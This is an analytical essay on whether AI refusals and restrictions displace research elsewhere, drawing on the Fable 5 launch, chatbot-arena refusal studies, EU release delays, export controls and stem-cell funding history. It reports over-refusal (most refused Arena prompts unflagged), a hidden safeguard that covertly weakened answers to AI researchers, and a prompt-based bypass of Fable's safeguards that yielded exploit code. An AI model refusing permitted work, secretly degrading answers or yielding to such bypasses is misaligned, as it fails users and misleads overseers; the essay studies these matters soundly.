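Suppose an engineer at a careless company asks Fable to help speed up a training run, is refused, and gets the help from another model. The company loses whatever advantage Fable had over that model, whose developer gains some business. The refusal slows the company considerably if Fable is far ahead at this kind of work, but it achieves little and loses Anthropic a customer if a rival is nearly as good.

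In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it hid the limits because a visible safeguard, which users can probe, has to be robust, and that takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false alarms.

AI researchers objected within hours. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to have his access to the best models for his work taken away in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was keeping its top model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would widen the gap in power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy made the charge that laboratories use safety to justify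 monopoly more credible. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared it would hamper people building AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Whether Neyshabur's worry is justified depends on how precise the classifier was. Anthropic says it narrowly targets frontier language-model development and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. The estimate that it affects 0.03% of traffic is consistent with this, but that traffic could still be a large share of the work of the few people affected.

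The day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as biology requests did. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals. Anthropic has not done so, and the help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 still lists distributed training infrastructure, chip design and some low-level programming for non-standard chips among the tasks that trigger a switch.

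The critics in Goldman's article complain about trust, and none of them mentions having moved any work. Loss of trust could still cause more switching than refusals do. Researchers who can see the limits can take only the blocked requests elsewhere, but if the limits are hidden, any weak answer about training code might be deliberate, so a cautious researcher might move the whole project. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, makes a similar distinction. It calls the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and reserves its criticism for the limits on AI development.

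Hidden limits would also distort measurements of displacement. A researcher who left because of them would probably say that the model was bad at the job, so the departure would be recorded in a survey as due to quality rather than to the limits.

### Votes on chatbot answers

Larger samples come from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used these votes to measure how much people dislike refusals. He took 49,938 single-prompt comparisons, labelled 3,500 of the answers by hand, and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier distinguished refusals on ethical or safety grounds from refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current prices, and it matched the hand labels 88% of the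 time.

Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals won 16%, and ethical refusals won 8%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won 4% of the time. After Pasch controlled for which models were competing and for features such as answer length, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points.

Users objected to warnings much less than to refusals. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of their comparisons with ordinary answers. Among outright refusals, longer ones did better than short ones. This suggests that people mostly object to getting nothing useful.

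Pasch also ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags material such as violence, hate and illegal activity, and found that 70% were not flagged. Many of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Users disliked refusals of unflagged prompts slightly more, with ethical refusals winning 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. The 70% figure may mean that many of the refusals were unnecessary, though a tool built to catch abusive content could easily miss a request that is dangerous for technical reasons.

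Users who vote against a refusal may not go on to change models. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, come closer to measuring that decision by using LMArena votes to estimate how moderation affects market shares. They use a discrete-choice model, a standard economic tool for inferring what people value from the options they pick. The analyst assumes that each option's value to the user depends on its features and on chance, and that the user picks the option with the higher value. The analyst then estimates the values that make the observed choices most likely. In Kireyev and Vitorino's version, users also choose whether to write a safe or a risky prompt, and they judge the language models knowing that some may refuse.

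The simplest form of such a model, with invented numbers, shows how a weaker model can gain from a stronger one's refusals. Give an answer from a proprietary model a value of 2, an answer from a weaker open model a value of 1, and a refusal a value of −1. In the common "logit" form, the chance that a user prefers option A to option B is

e^A ÷ (e^A + e^B).

The proprietary model wins 73% of comparisons with the open model when both answer, and 12% when it refuses. If it refused 40% of risky prompts and the open model refused none, it would win 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 12%, or about 49%, of comparisons on those prompts. The open model would win slightly more than half despite giving worse answers.

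Kireyev and Vitorino find this pattern in their estimates. Proprietary models give better answers and hold larger market shares, but they refuse more often, which lets lower-quality open models compete effectively for risky prompts. They also find that requiring the same moderation of every model could concentrate the market further in favour of the proprietary ones. In the invented example, if both models had to refuse the same 40% of risky prompts, refusals would give users no reason to prefer either model, and the proprietary model's share would rise from 49% to about 64%.

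Kireyev and Vitorino say that rise in concentration could harm competition. A uniform rule should also reduce displacement, as wider coverage seems to do in emissions trading, but nobody can enforce it on models that people have already downloaded and altered.

The two studies support the claim that refusals push people towards models that answer, but they don't independently confirm each other, because both use votes from the same website. Voting there is also much easier than moving a research project to another model, since the second answer is already on the screen and choosing it takes no effort. A laboratory that changes models may have to rewrite its pipeline, get approval from its university and check that earlier results still hold, so votes could exaggerate how readily researchers switch. They could also understate it, since a researcher with a year's work at stake has far more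 reason to look for another model than someone whose request for a joke was refused.

### Refusals, price, privacy and quality

People leave a model for many reasons, and several applied to Fable 5 at once. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists both the biology fallbacks and the data policy as drawbacks, although he still thought it obviously the best model. The data policy required Anthropic to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable because it did not want Anthropic to keep its private questions. In a sense, Anthropic's safety measures drove this tester away, since Anthropic kept the data to detect misuse, but no classifier had refused anything.

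Price also affects whether researchers keep using a model. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, and planned to remove it from subscriptions on June 23, when subscribers would need to buy credits to keep using it. A biologist who cancelled that week might have been tired of fallbacks or unwilling to pay extra. The safeguards can also add to the bill, because Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model answers.

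Refusals can also make a model look less capable. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 24.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, compared with 29.0% for the supposedly weaker Opus 5. Anthropic ran Fable with its safeguards on and notes that they probably lowered its scores on the benchmarks in that comparison. A scientist who chose Opus 5 or a rival because of such a score could be reacting partly to the safeguards, perhaps without ever having been refused.

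Usage figures from 2026 would be hard to interpret for the same reason. In June the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Forlini notes, so for a time every Fable user had to use something else. Fable 5.1, released in September, cut the cost of typical work by about 25%, let eligible business customers avoid data retention, and loosened the cybersecurity safeguards. If security researchers returned to Fable that month, no one could tell from the total which change had attracted them.

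### What a measurement of r would need

None of these studies or cases measures r for automated research. The Hugging Face account describes one piece of work that moved but doesn't count similar work that stayed or stopped. Arena votes measure preferences, and Anthropic's published figures count how often safeguards trigger, not how much work they stop.

The last difference can be large. Suppose a classifier flags 200 research projects. The fallback model can finish 90 of them, and another 30 get through after the user rewords a request, so only 80 are stopped. If 24 of those 80 move to places with weaker controls, r is 30%, but only 12% of the flagged projects have moved. If eight of the 24 were about to leave anyway for a cheaper model, the refusals displaced only 16, and r is 20%.

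A developer could use its own records to learn part of what researchers do after a refusal. Classifiers score each request and block those above a threshold, so projects just above the threshold should closely resemble projects just below it. If accounts just above it become inactive more often, the refusals are probably the cause. The developer could also compare users whose questions the August update unblocked with virologists, for whom little changed. But the records would show only that an account had become inactive, so the developer would have to ask the researchers whether they had given up, moved to a stricter rival or downloaded an open-weight model.

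Surveys would work reasonably well for the university group but badly for people planning harm, who have no reason to answer honestly. This is a serious gap because determined users may switch far more often than casual ones, as the comparison of deepfakes with piracy suggested. A survey could show that 20% of refused biologists had moved their work and still reveal very little about the few people the safeguards exist to stop.

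## How developers and governments respond to one another's restrictions

When a government or a large developer tightens its rules, companies and other governments may respond by moving work out of the rules' reach, holding a product back from one market, loosening their own rules to compete, or copying the stricter rules. Only the first is itself displacement, but the others affect how much displacement follows and how harmful it is. A company that holds a product back doesn't move its research, though its customers may switch to another provider. Loosening rules weakens the controls at a possible destination, which raises the destination factor, k. Copying stricter rules leaves fewer places for displaced work to go.

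### Regulatory arbitrage as a game

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, writing in the Stigler Center's publication ProMarket, treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company chooses to comply or evade. The government can then tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Finally, a company can leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

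When several countries are involved, governments also compete for investment, and companies can use that competition to seek better terms from each government. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What governments and companies do |
|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep different rules and accept some arbitrage |
| International harmonization | Governments align their rules through treaties or mutual recognition |
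| Unilateral imposition (the "Brussels Effect") | Companies follow the strictest large market's rule everywhere, because making several versions costs too much |
| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules at any cost, and companies build separate products or leave |

Displaced research would be least restricted under multiple local regimes and most restricted under harmonization. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), the journal article this account draws on, argues that governments must trade off the arbitrage that comes from tolerating regulatory differences against the fragmentation that comes from suppressing arbitrage.

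Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to fragment, with countries cooperating only where it brings real economic benefits. They think a Brussels Effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. They suggest that companies may have read President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, as an invitation to shift operations to the United States. Their framework describes what companies stand to gain by moving, but they don't count how many have moved.

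### Industry's warnings and a reply

AI companies have made the competitive argument directly to governments. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google each answered a US government request for advice on its AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's description of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's reference to a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Both companies would save money under lighter rules, so their submissions are better evidence of what they wanted from the government than of what they would do if they didn't get it.

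In May 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive had said the company might leave the EU if regulation there was too burdensome. Three years later, OpenAI was still releasing models in Europe.

Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that giving up safety rules to win a race makes sense only if moving faster gives a country a lasting lead, safety rules slow innovation a great deal, and getting ahead without safeguards makes the country more secure. The paper disputes all three assumptions. Against the first, it points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a few months of extra speed bring very little advantage.

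That evidence also supports critics of strict screening. If capabilities spread within months, a country gains little by deregulating, but a researcher whose work is stopped in one place will also soon find a capable model elsewhere.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment tends to flow towards regulated markets. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This evidence is only modestly reassuring about AI research, which is much easier to move than a factory. His case on the third assumption is stronger, because deregulation removes safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons at home as well as abroad. A country that loosens its rules to prevent displacement therefore accepts at home the weaker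 controls it was worried about elsewhere.

### Models held back from Europe

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has the best data on how developers respond to national rules. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and records whether each reached the EU and the UK as soon as it reached the United States. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

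The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely main reason for each delay. The 68 cases evidently count a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26, which add up to nearly 68. They tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

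Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more difficulty than text models. Euronews (2026) reports that companies also commonly blame the EU's AI Act and its Digital Markets Act, depending on the product. However, GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law outside data protection had delayed a model. The AI Act had little opportunity to cause delays, because its provisions on general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ended.

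Although the EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, the EU's rate is higher. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to explain how the law applies to language models. If GovAI is right, a government could reduce delays by telling companies sooner what the law requires, without weakening it.

Public sources are weak evidence of why a product was delayed, because a company that would like lighter rules has a reason to blame regulation, and outsiders can rarely check. The delays are easier to verify, and they were mostly minor for users who wanted the best model. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Developers there could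 already reach the model through the API, so the delay would not have affected an automated research pipeline. Delays also became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model was late in the UK or the EU.

These figures show that companies sometimes hold products back in response to national rules, though less often than the industry's complaints might suggest. They cannot show that research moved, because GovAI counted where companies released models, not where their researchers work or run experiments. Meta could have delayed a quarter of its European releases without transferring any projects. The data also don't cover what European customers did while they waited, so they leave out any who turned to an open-weight model.

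GovAI adds that US national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. In 2026, developers released a few models, including Claude Mythos, only to selected organizations, and in June the US government caused Anthropic to withdraw its two best models from all users.

### The export-control directive of June 12, 2026

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter on June 12, three days after it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter ordered it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg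 Traurig calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

The rule was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The result resembles a Brussels Effect with Washington as the source.

The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to bypass Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. It says weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities,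 and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

If Anthropic is right, the directive was close to the worst case in the earlier formula, because it stopped all work on two models (a high w) while removing very little hazard (a low q). Even a small strengthening effect could then outweigh the benefit. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its account. Officials may also have worried about what else the same technique could unlock.

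On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

Meanwhile the Chinese developer Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face turned to in July. Some accounts misdate the release. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, puts the open release one day after the ban. According to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, Z.ai made the model available to subscribers of its coding plan on June 13 and published the weights on June 16. A model with 753 billion parameters cannot be trained in a few days, so the directive cannot have caused Z.ai to develop GLM-5.2,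 though it could have led users to switch to it.

### Whether Fable's users moved to GLM-5.2

The directive displaced work to GLM-5.2 only if people used GLM-5.2 for work they would otherwise have done with Fable. The most direct evidence comes from software developers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked the pull requests (proposed code changes) that 297 people who had used Fable during its first three days made on the public site GitHub. Anthropic's coding tool can add a line to a pull request that names the model it used.

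In those three days, 82% of pull requests with a Claude label named Fable. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable and 75% named Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best model. Most of the labelled work therefore stayed with the same developer, under much the same controls.

Those percentages exclude anyone who stopped using Claude. Hua's count of all the group's pull requests partly makes up for this. The share with any Claude label was 6.7% before Fable's release, rose to 16.5% in the three days when Fable was new, and returned to 6.7% during the suspension. If many of these developers had abandoned Claude for a Chinese model, the share should have fallen below its original level. The group also opened slightly more pull requests per day than before. But the labels cover only a small part of the group's work, and Hua cannot see which model, if any, produced the rest.

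Hua's main result helps explain why so few people needed to leave. Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests that developers merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Opus was good enough for everyday coding. A biologist or mathematician working at the limit of Fable's abilities might have missed it more.

A second set of figures comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* calculated each vendor's weekly share of the text that users sent in June and concluded that GLM had taken Anthropic's customers, but that conclusion is less plausible when the vendors are grouped.

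| Share of OpenRouter traffic (%) | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| All others | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

Between the second and fourth weeks, Anthropic lost 3.1 points and the four other Chinese vendors lost 8.5, so GLM could have gained its whole share from those vendors. The zeros for GLM also seem to leave out its previous model, GLM-5.1. By the blog's own daily figures, that model had about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of traffic.

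The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's share peaked in the week it launched Fable, so measuring from that week gives a larger drop than measuring from the week before. At the end of June, its share was 1.5 points lower than in the week before the launch, but total traffic had grown by a third, so Anthropic was handling more text than it had then. If Fable had stayed available, Anthropic's share might have kept rising, in which case the directive reduced its share by more than either comparison suggests.

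On Monday June 15, the first working day without Fable, GLM-5.1 handled 50 billion tokens, slightly less than usual. Traffic to GLM jumped on Tuesday, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2. People would probably have rushed to try the new model even if Fable had still been running. Some of them may have been looking for a replacement, but the daily totals don't distinguish them from people who were just curious.

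American companies had also been moving to Chinese models for months. Quartz (2026) reported in early July that US firms on OpenRouter had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since February 8, peaking at 46%, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. OpenRouter's analyst cited price, since open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that the share rose to about 60% in July, when Fable was already available again.

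The price gap was large enough to explain a good deal of switching. According to a July article in Fortune (2026), Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The article also reports that the crypto company Coinbase halved its AI spending by steering employees to Kimi and GLM, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi its "lower-level work". Neither company was using these models to get around a refusal.

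OpenRouter attracts developers who compare models and switch often, so its data probably overstate how readily businesses in general switch. Among customers of the payments company Ramp that spent anything on AI, 6.1% paid for a platform that serves open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) infers substantial switching costs from the fact that many users keep paying several times the price of an open model.

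None of these sources covers scientific research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) comes closer, tracking which models were used in scientific papers up to June 2026. Use of open-weight models rose among all groups of authors, and rose most among those at Chinese institutions. The rise began long before the directive. Whatever its cause, it means that more researchers know how to use open-weight models, the most likely destination for displaced work.

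The usage data provide little evidence that the directive displaced much work to GLM-5.2, though they don't rule out a small effect. A cleaner test would compare foreign users with American ones, since the directive targeted only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off both groups.

Nineteen days may also be too short to see the main effect. Sureka's *Washington export curbs on Anthropic models lift competitive pressure from Chinese AI* summarizes a Financial Times argument that companies will see more risk in building on American models once Washington has switched one off without notice, and that export controls work badly on products with easy substitutes. A company that sets up a Chinese model as a backup hasn't moved any work to it yet, but can do so more easily the next time an American model is cut off.

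Earlier US restrictions offer some evidence of slower adaptation. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers "forked" language-model projects on GitHub, or made their own copies to modify. Around major US policy events, including the export controls on chips, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China (about one extra copy a week for every seven projects) and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Jin and colleagues present this as an association. Chinese developers were also releasing many more open models in those years, with Beijing's encouragement, so the controls were only one of several reasons to fork a project.

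### Loosening to compete

A government that fears losing AI companies can relax its rules before any leave. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, though Congress did not enact it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that supporters of the ban warned the country would lose the AI race to China without it.

The British case is less clear. Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update!* (2026) says that the UK has promised AI legislation but passed little binding law, and it predicts that a "Washington effect", the pull of America's lighter approach, will last. But delaying a new law is different from weakening an existing one, and Britain may have had other reasons to wait.

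AI Central, a newsletter, reports that EU negotiators agreed on May 7, 2026 to ease the AI Act by postponing its obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards that companies would need in order to comply. Many people would attribute it to competitive pressure, which may also have contributed, but the delay alone does not show which reason mattered more.

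The evidence is more direct for developers because some have said in writing that they respond to one another's restrictions. Anthropic did so when it dropped its unconditional safety promises. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* raises concerns about policies that let companies lower their safeguards in response to competitors' releases.

The reasoning behind such policies makes sense for a single company, since refusing to explain something dangerous prevents little harm if a rival's model already explains it. But when several developers reason this way about one another, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest, even if none of them has lost any customers.

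Anthropic's plan for judging jailbreaks, techniques that get around a model's safeguards, has a milder version of the same feature. After the June directive, the company began drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. A jailbreak that scores high on that criterion today will score lower once an open-weight model offers the same capability. The scale would keep developers from overreacting to trivial findings, but it also makes their response depend on what the least restricted available model can do.

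### How a rule on one company can weaken another's effort

A restriction can backfire even without competition. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, the damage comes from two companies that work together: the creator of a general-purpose model and the specialist that adapts it.

The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for the creator, the specialist or both. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the creator builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise that level while adapting the model. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

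An example with invented numbers shows how the result arises. Each unit of safety brings in 4 in revenue, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the number of units it adds. With no rule, each company adds one unit, so the product reaches a safety level of 2. Each company then receives 4 in revenue, pays 1 in costs and keeps 3.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 1.8. The creator can then invest nothing in safety and leave all of it to the specialist. The specialist's costs rise to 1.8², or 3.24, but its share of revenue is 3.6, so it still makes a profit of 0.36 and stays. The creator also receives 3.6, pays nothing, and is better off than before. The finished product has a safety level of 1.8, which is lower than with no rule.

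In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 makes the finished product less safe than it would be with no rule. Below 1.5, the creator earns more by carrying on as before. Above 2, the product is safer than with no rule, but the specialist bears nearly all the cost.

A rule that binds both companies can do better. If the creator must add at least 1.2 and the final product must reach 2.4, each company adds 1.2 and keeps 3.36 (4.8 in revenue minus 1.44 in costs). The product is safer and both companies earn more. Neither would have added that much alone, because it would have paid the whole cost of its extra effort and received half the revenue, but the rule lets each rely on the other to do its share.

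The model does not include national borders, so it cannot show whether work would move abroad. But national rules could create the same arrangement. A country might regulate the local companies that adapt AI models but be unable to regulate the foreign developer that makes them. The developer could then do less on safety and leave those companies to make up the difference, even if no work moved abroad.

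### Copying the stricter rule

Three large American states have adopted similar laws on frontier AI, which is some evidence that governments do not mostly respond to strict rules by undercutting them. The states would be a likely place to see undercutting, since a company can move between them without leaving the country. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

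The later laws are stricter in these respects than the first, the opposite of a race to the bottom. It is harder to establish whether the states copied one another. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares several state bills with the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary policies. It finds a broad but imperfect consensus and describes governments and companies as having shaped each other's approach. The laws may therefore be similar partly because legislators codified what the leading developers already did.

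That would make the laws easy to comply with, and it limits what can be learned from them about displacement. A duty to publish a safety framework gives a developer little reason to move, and none of the three requirements described here obliges it to refuse or withhold particular research. States might be much less willing to copy a rule that made local companies lose customers.

Restrictions also show signs of spreading between developers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. A researcher who lost access to Fable in June could not simply have moved to OpenAI's newest model. In this case, though, one government applied pressure twice, and that pressure did not restrict GLM-5.2.

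The EU can also discourage relocation through Article 2 of the AI Act, which applies the Act's rules to any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A developer that moves from Paris to San Francisco must still follow those rules if it keeps serving European customers. It can avoid them only by leaving the EU market, and GovAI's figures suggest that companies seldom stay out for long.

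This approach works for products but much less well for research. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. A developer could run an unreleased model on hazardous problems outside Europe without ever selling access to it. If it then published the results, as OpenAI did with its 722 manuscripts, a reader in Paris could download them even though the model had never entered the EU market.

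## How much activity moved after earlier restrictions

Claude Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, which gave research little time to move. Older restrictions on other activities lasted for years, and researchers have measured what followed several of them. The closest precedent is a limit on US government funding for stem cell research. It denied government money to scientists who badly wanted to continue and who had other sources of funding and colleagues in more permissive countries. But nobody held back finished results, so the precedent is a better guide to what researchers do when they are refused than to what happens when a developer withholds a finished paper.

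### The 2001 limits on stem cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, which makes them useful for studying early development and perhaps for repairing damaged tissue. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Many people object to the research because obtaining the cells destroys an embryo. Once a laboratory has derived a line of cells, though, the cells keep multiplying, so other laboratories can use them without destroying another embryo.

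On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing human embryonic stem cell lines, but not the creation of new lines or any work on them. Companies, donors and states could still fund both. A scientist who took federal money and also worked on new lines had to run two physically separate laboratories. President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009.

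The existing lines were a poor substitute for new ones. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, report that only 21 of the 78 approved lines were fit for research and that scientists actively used four. Even so, the policy was restrictive mainly compared with what scientists had hoped for. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had invited proposals in 2000 but made no grants. Bush's policy created the first clear route to federal funding for this work, but excluded the part that scientists considered most promising.

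### A shortfall in American follow-up research

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates how much research American scientists would have done without the limits. It starts with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a report the NIH published two months before Bush's announcement. For each year up to 2007, it counts the later papers that cited those 16, separating papers with an American corresponding author from the rest.

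A falling American share would not by itself show that the policy had an effect, because other countries were doing more science of every kind. Furman and colleagues therefore made the same counts for RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. It was also an American breakthrough of 1998 and attracted similar excitement, but it was not restricted. If the American share fell in both fields, the cause was probably something general, such as China's growing investment in science. The researchers attributed any extra fall in stem cells to the policy and the uncertainty around it. Economists call this comparison difference in differences.

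By this measure, American follow-up research was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. Over the whole period, the shortfall was 35–40%. By 2007, the estimated shortfall was about 21%, too small to distinguish from zero with the data available.

The August announcement can't explain all of the drop in 2001, because a paper usually takes six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues think that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged researchers. If so, the prospect of a restriction can stop research before the restriction exists, and a study that measures only from the official date will miss part of the effect.

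Money explains much of the recovery. Output fell by about 33% on average at the 25 top-ranked American universities and by 46% at other American institutions. The top universities recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors for it by 2006. State governments also promised funds, but the first to pay for research projects, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

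Working with foreign partners also helped. The number of papers written entirely by researchers in the United States fell the most, while the number that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 and then returned to its expected level.

Furman and colleagues measured American output relative to foreign output, so none of these figures is a displacement rate. Suppose the United States and the rest of the world would each have produced 100 papers. If Americans abandon 33 and nobody else writes them, the ratio is 67 to 100, or about two-thirds. If Americans abandon 20 and foreign scientists write all 20, the ratio is 80 to 120, which is also two-thirds. A relative fall of a third could mean that none of the stopped work moved or that all of it did.

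An estimate of foreign output could in principle separate the two cases. Setting aside the extra drop in American work, follow-up research on stem cells in 2002 and 2003 was 7% above the level expected from the RNA interference papers. But the margin of error runs from about 43% below that level to double it.

### No clear loss in the decade as a whole

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and recorded every author's country. They sorted countries other than the United States into 34 with flexible policies, such as Britain, Israel and China, and ten with constrained ones, such as Germany and Japan, then compared each group's share of the papers with its share in two unrestricted fields.

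| Share of papers, about 1999–2010 (%) | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34 | 29 | 34 |
| Flexible countries | 54 | 43 | 37 |
| Constrained countries | 11 | 28 | 25 |

The American share was at least as high in the restricted field as in the others, so Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on total American output. They argue that it mainly shifted the research towards states and countries with more permissive rules and more money.

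The flexible countries' large share could have arisen without any work moving there, because when one group drops out, the other groups' shares rise. The shares for other stem cells are a rough guide to what would have happened without restrictions. If 100 papers were divided that way, constrained countries would have 28. If scientists there abandoned 19 of those and nobody else did the work, 81 papers would remain, with 53% from flexible countries, 36% from the United States and 11% from constrained countries. Those are almost exactly the real shares.

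The choice of research partners is better evidence. From 2002 to 2010, American stem cell scientists wrote papers with colleagues in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in constrained ones. In the two comparison fields, the ratio was 1.5. Japan was one of the Americans' top two partners in those fields but ranked ninth for human embryonic stem cells. This pattern is hard to explain unless the rules influenced where scientists chose to collaborate, although some of it may reflect the rules in Japan and Germany more than those in the United States.

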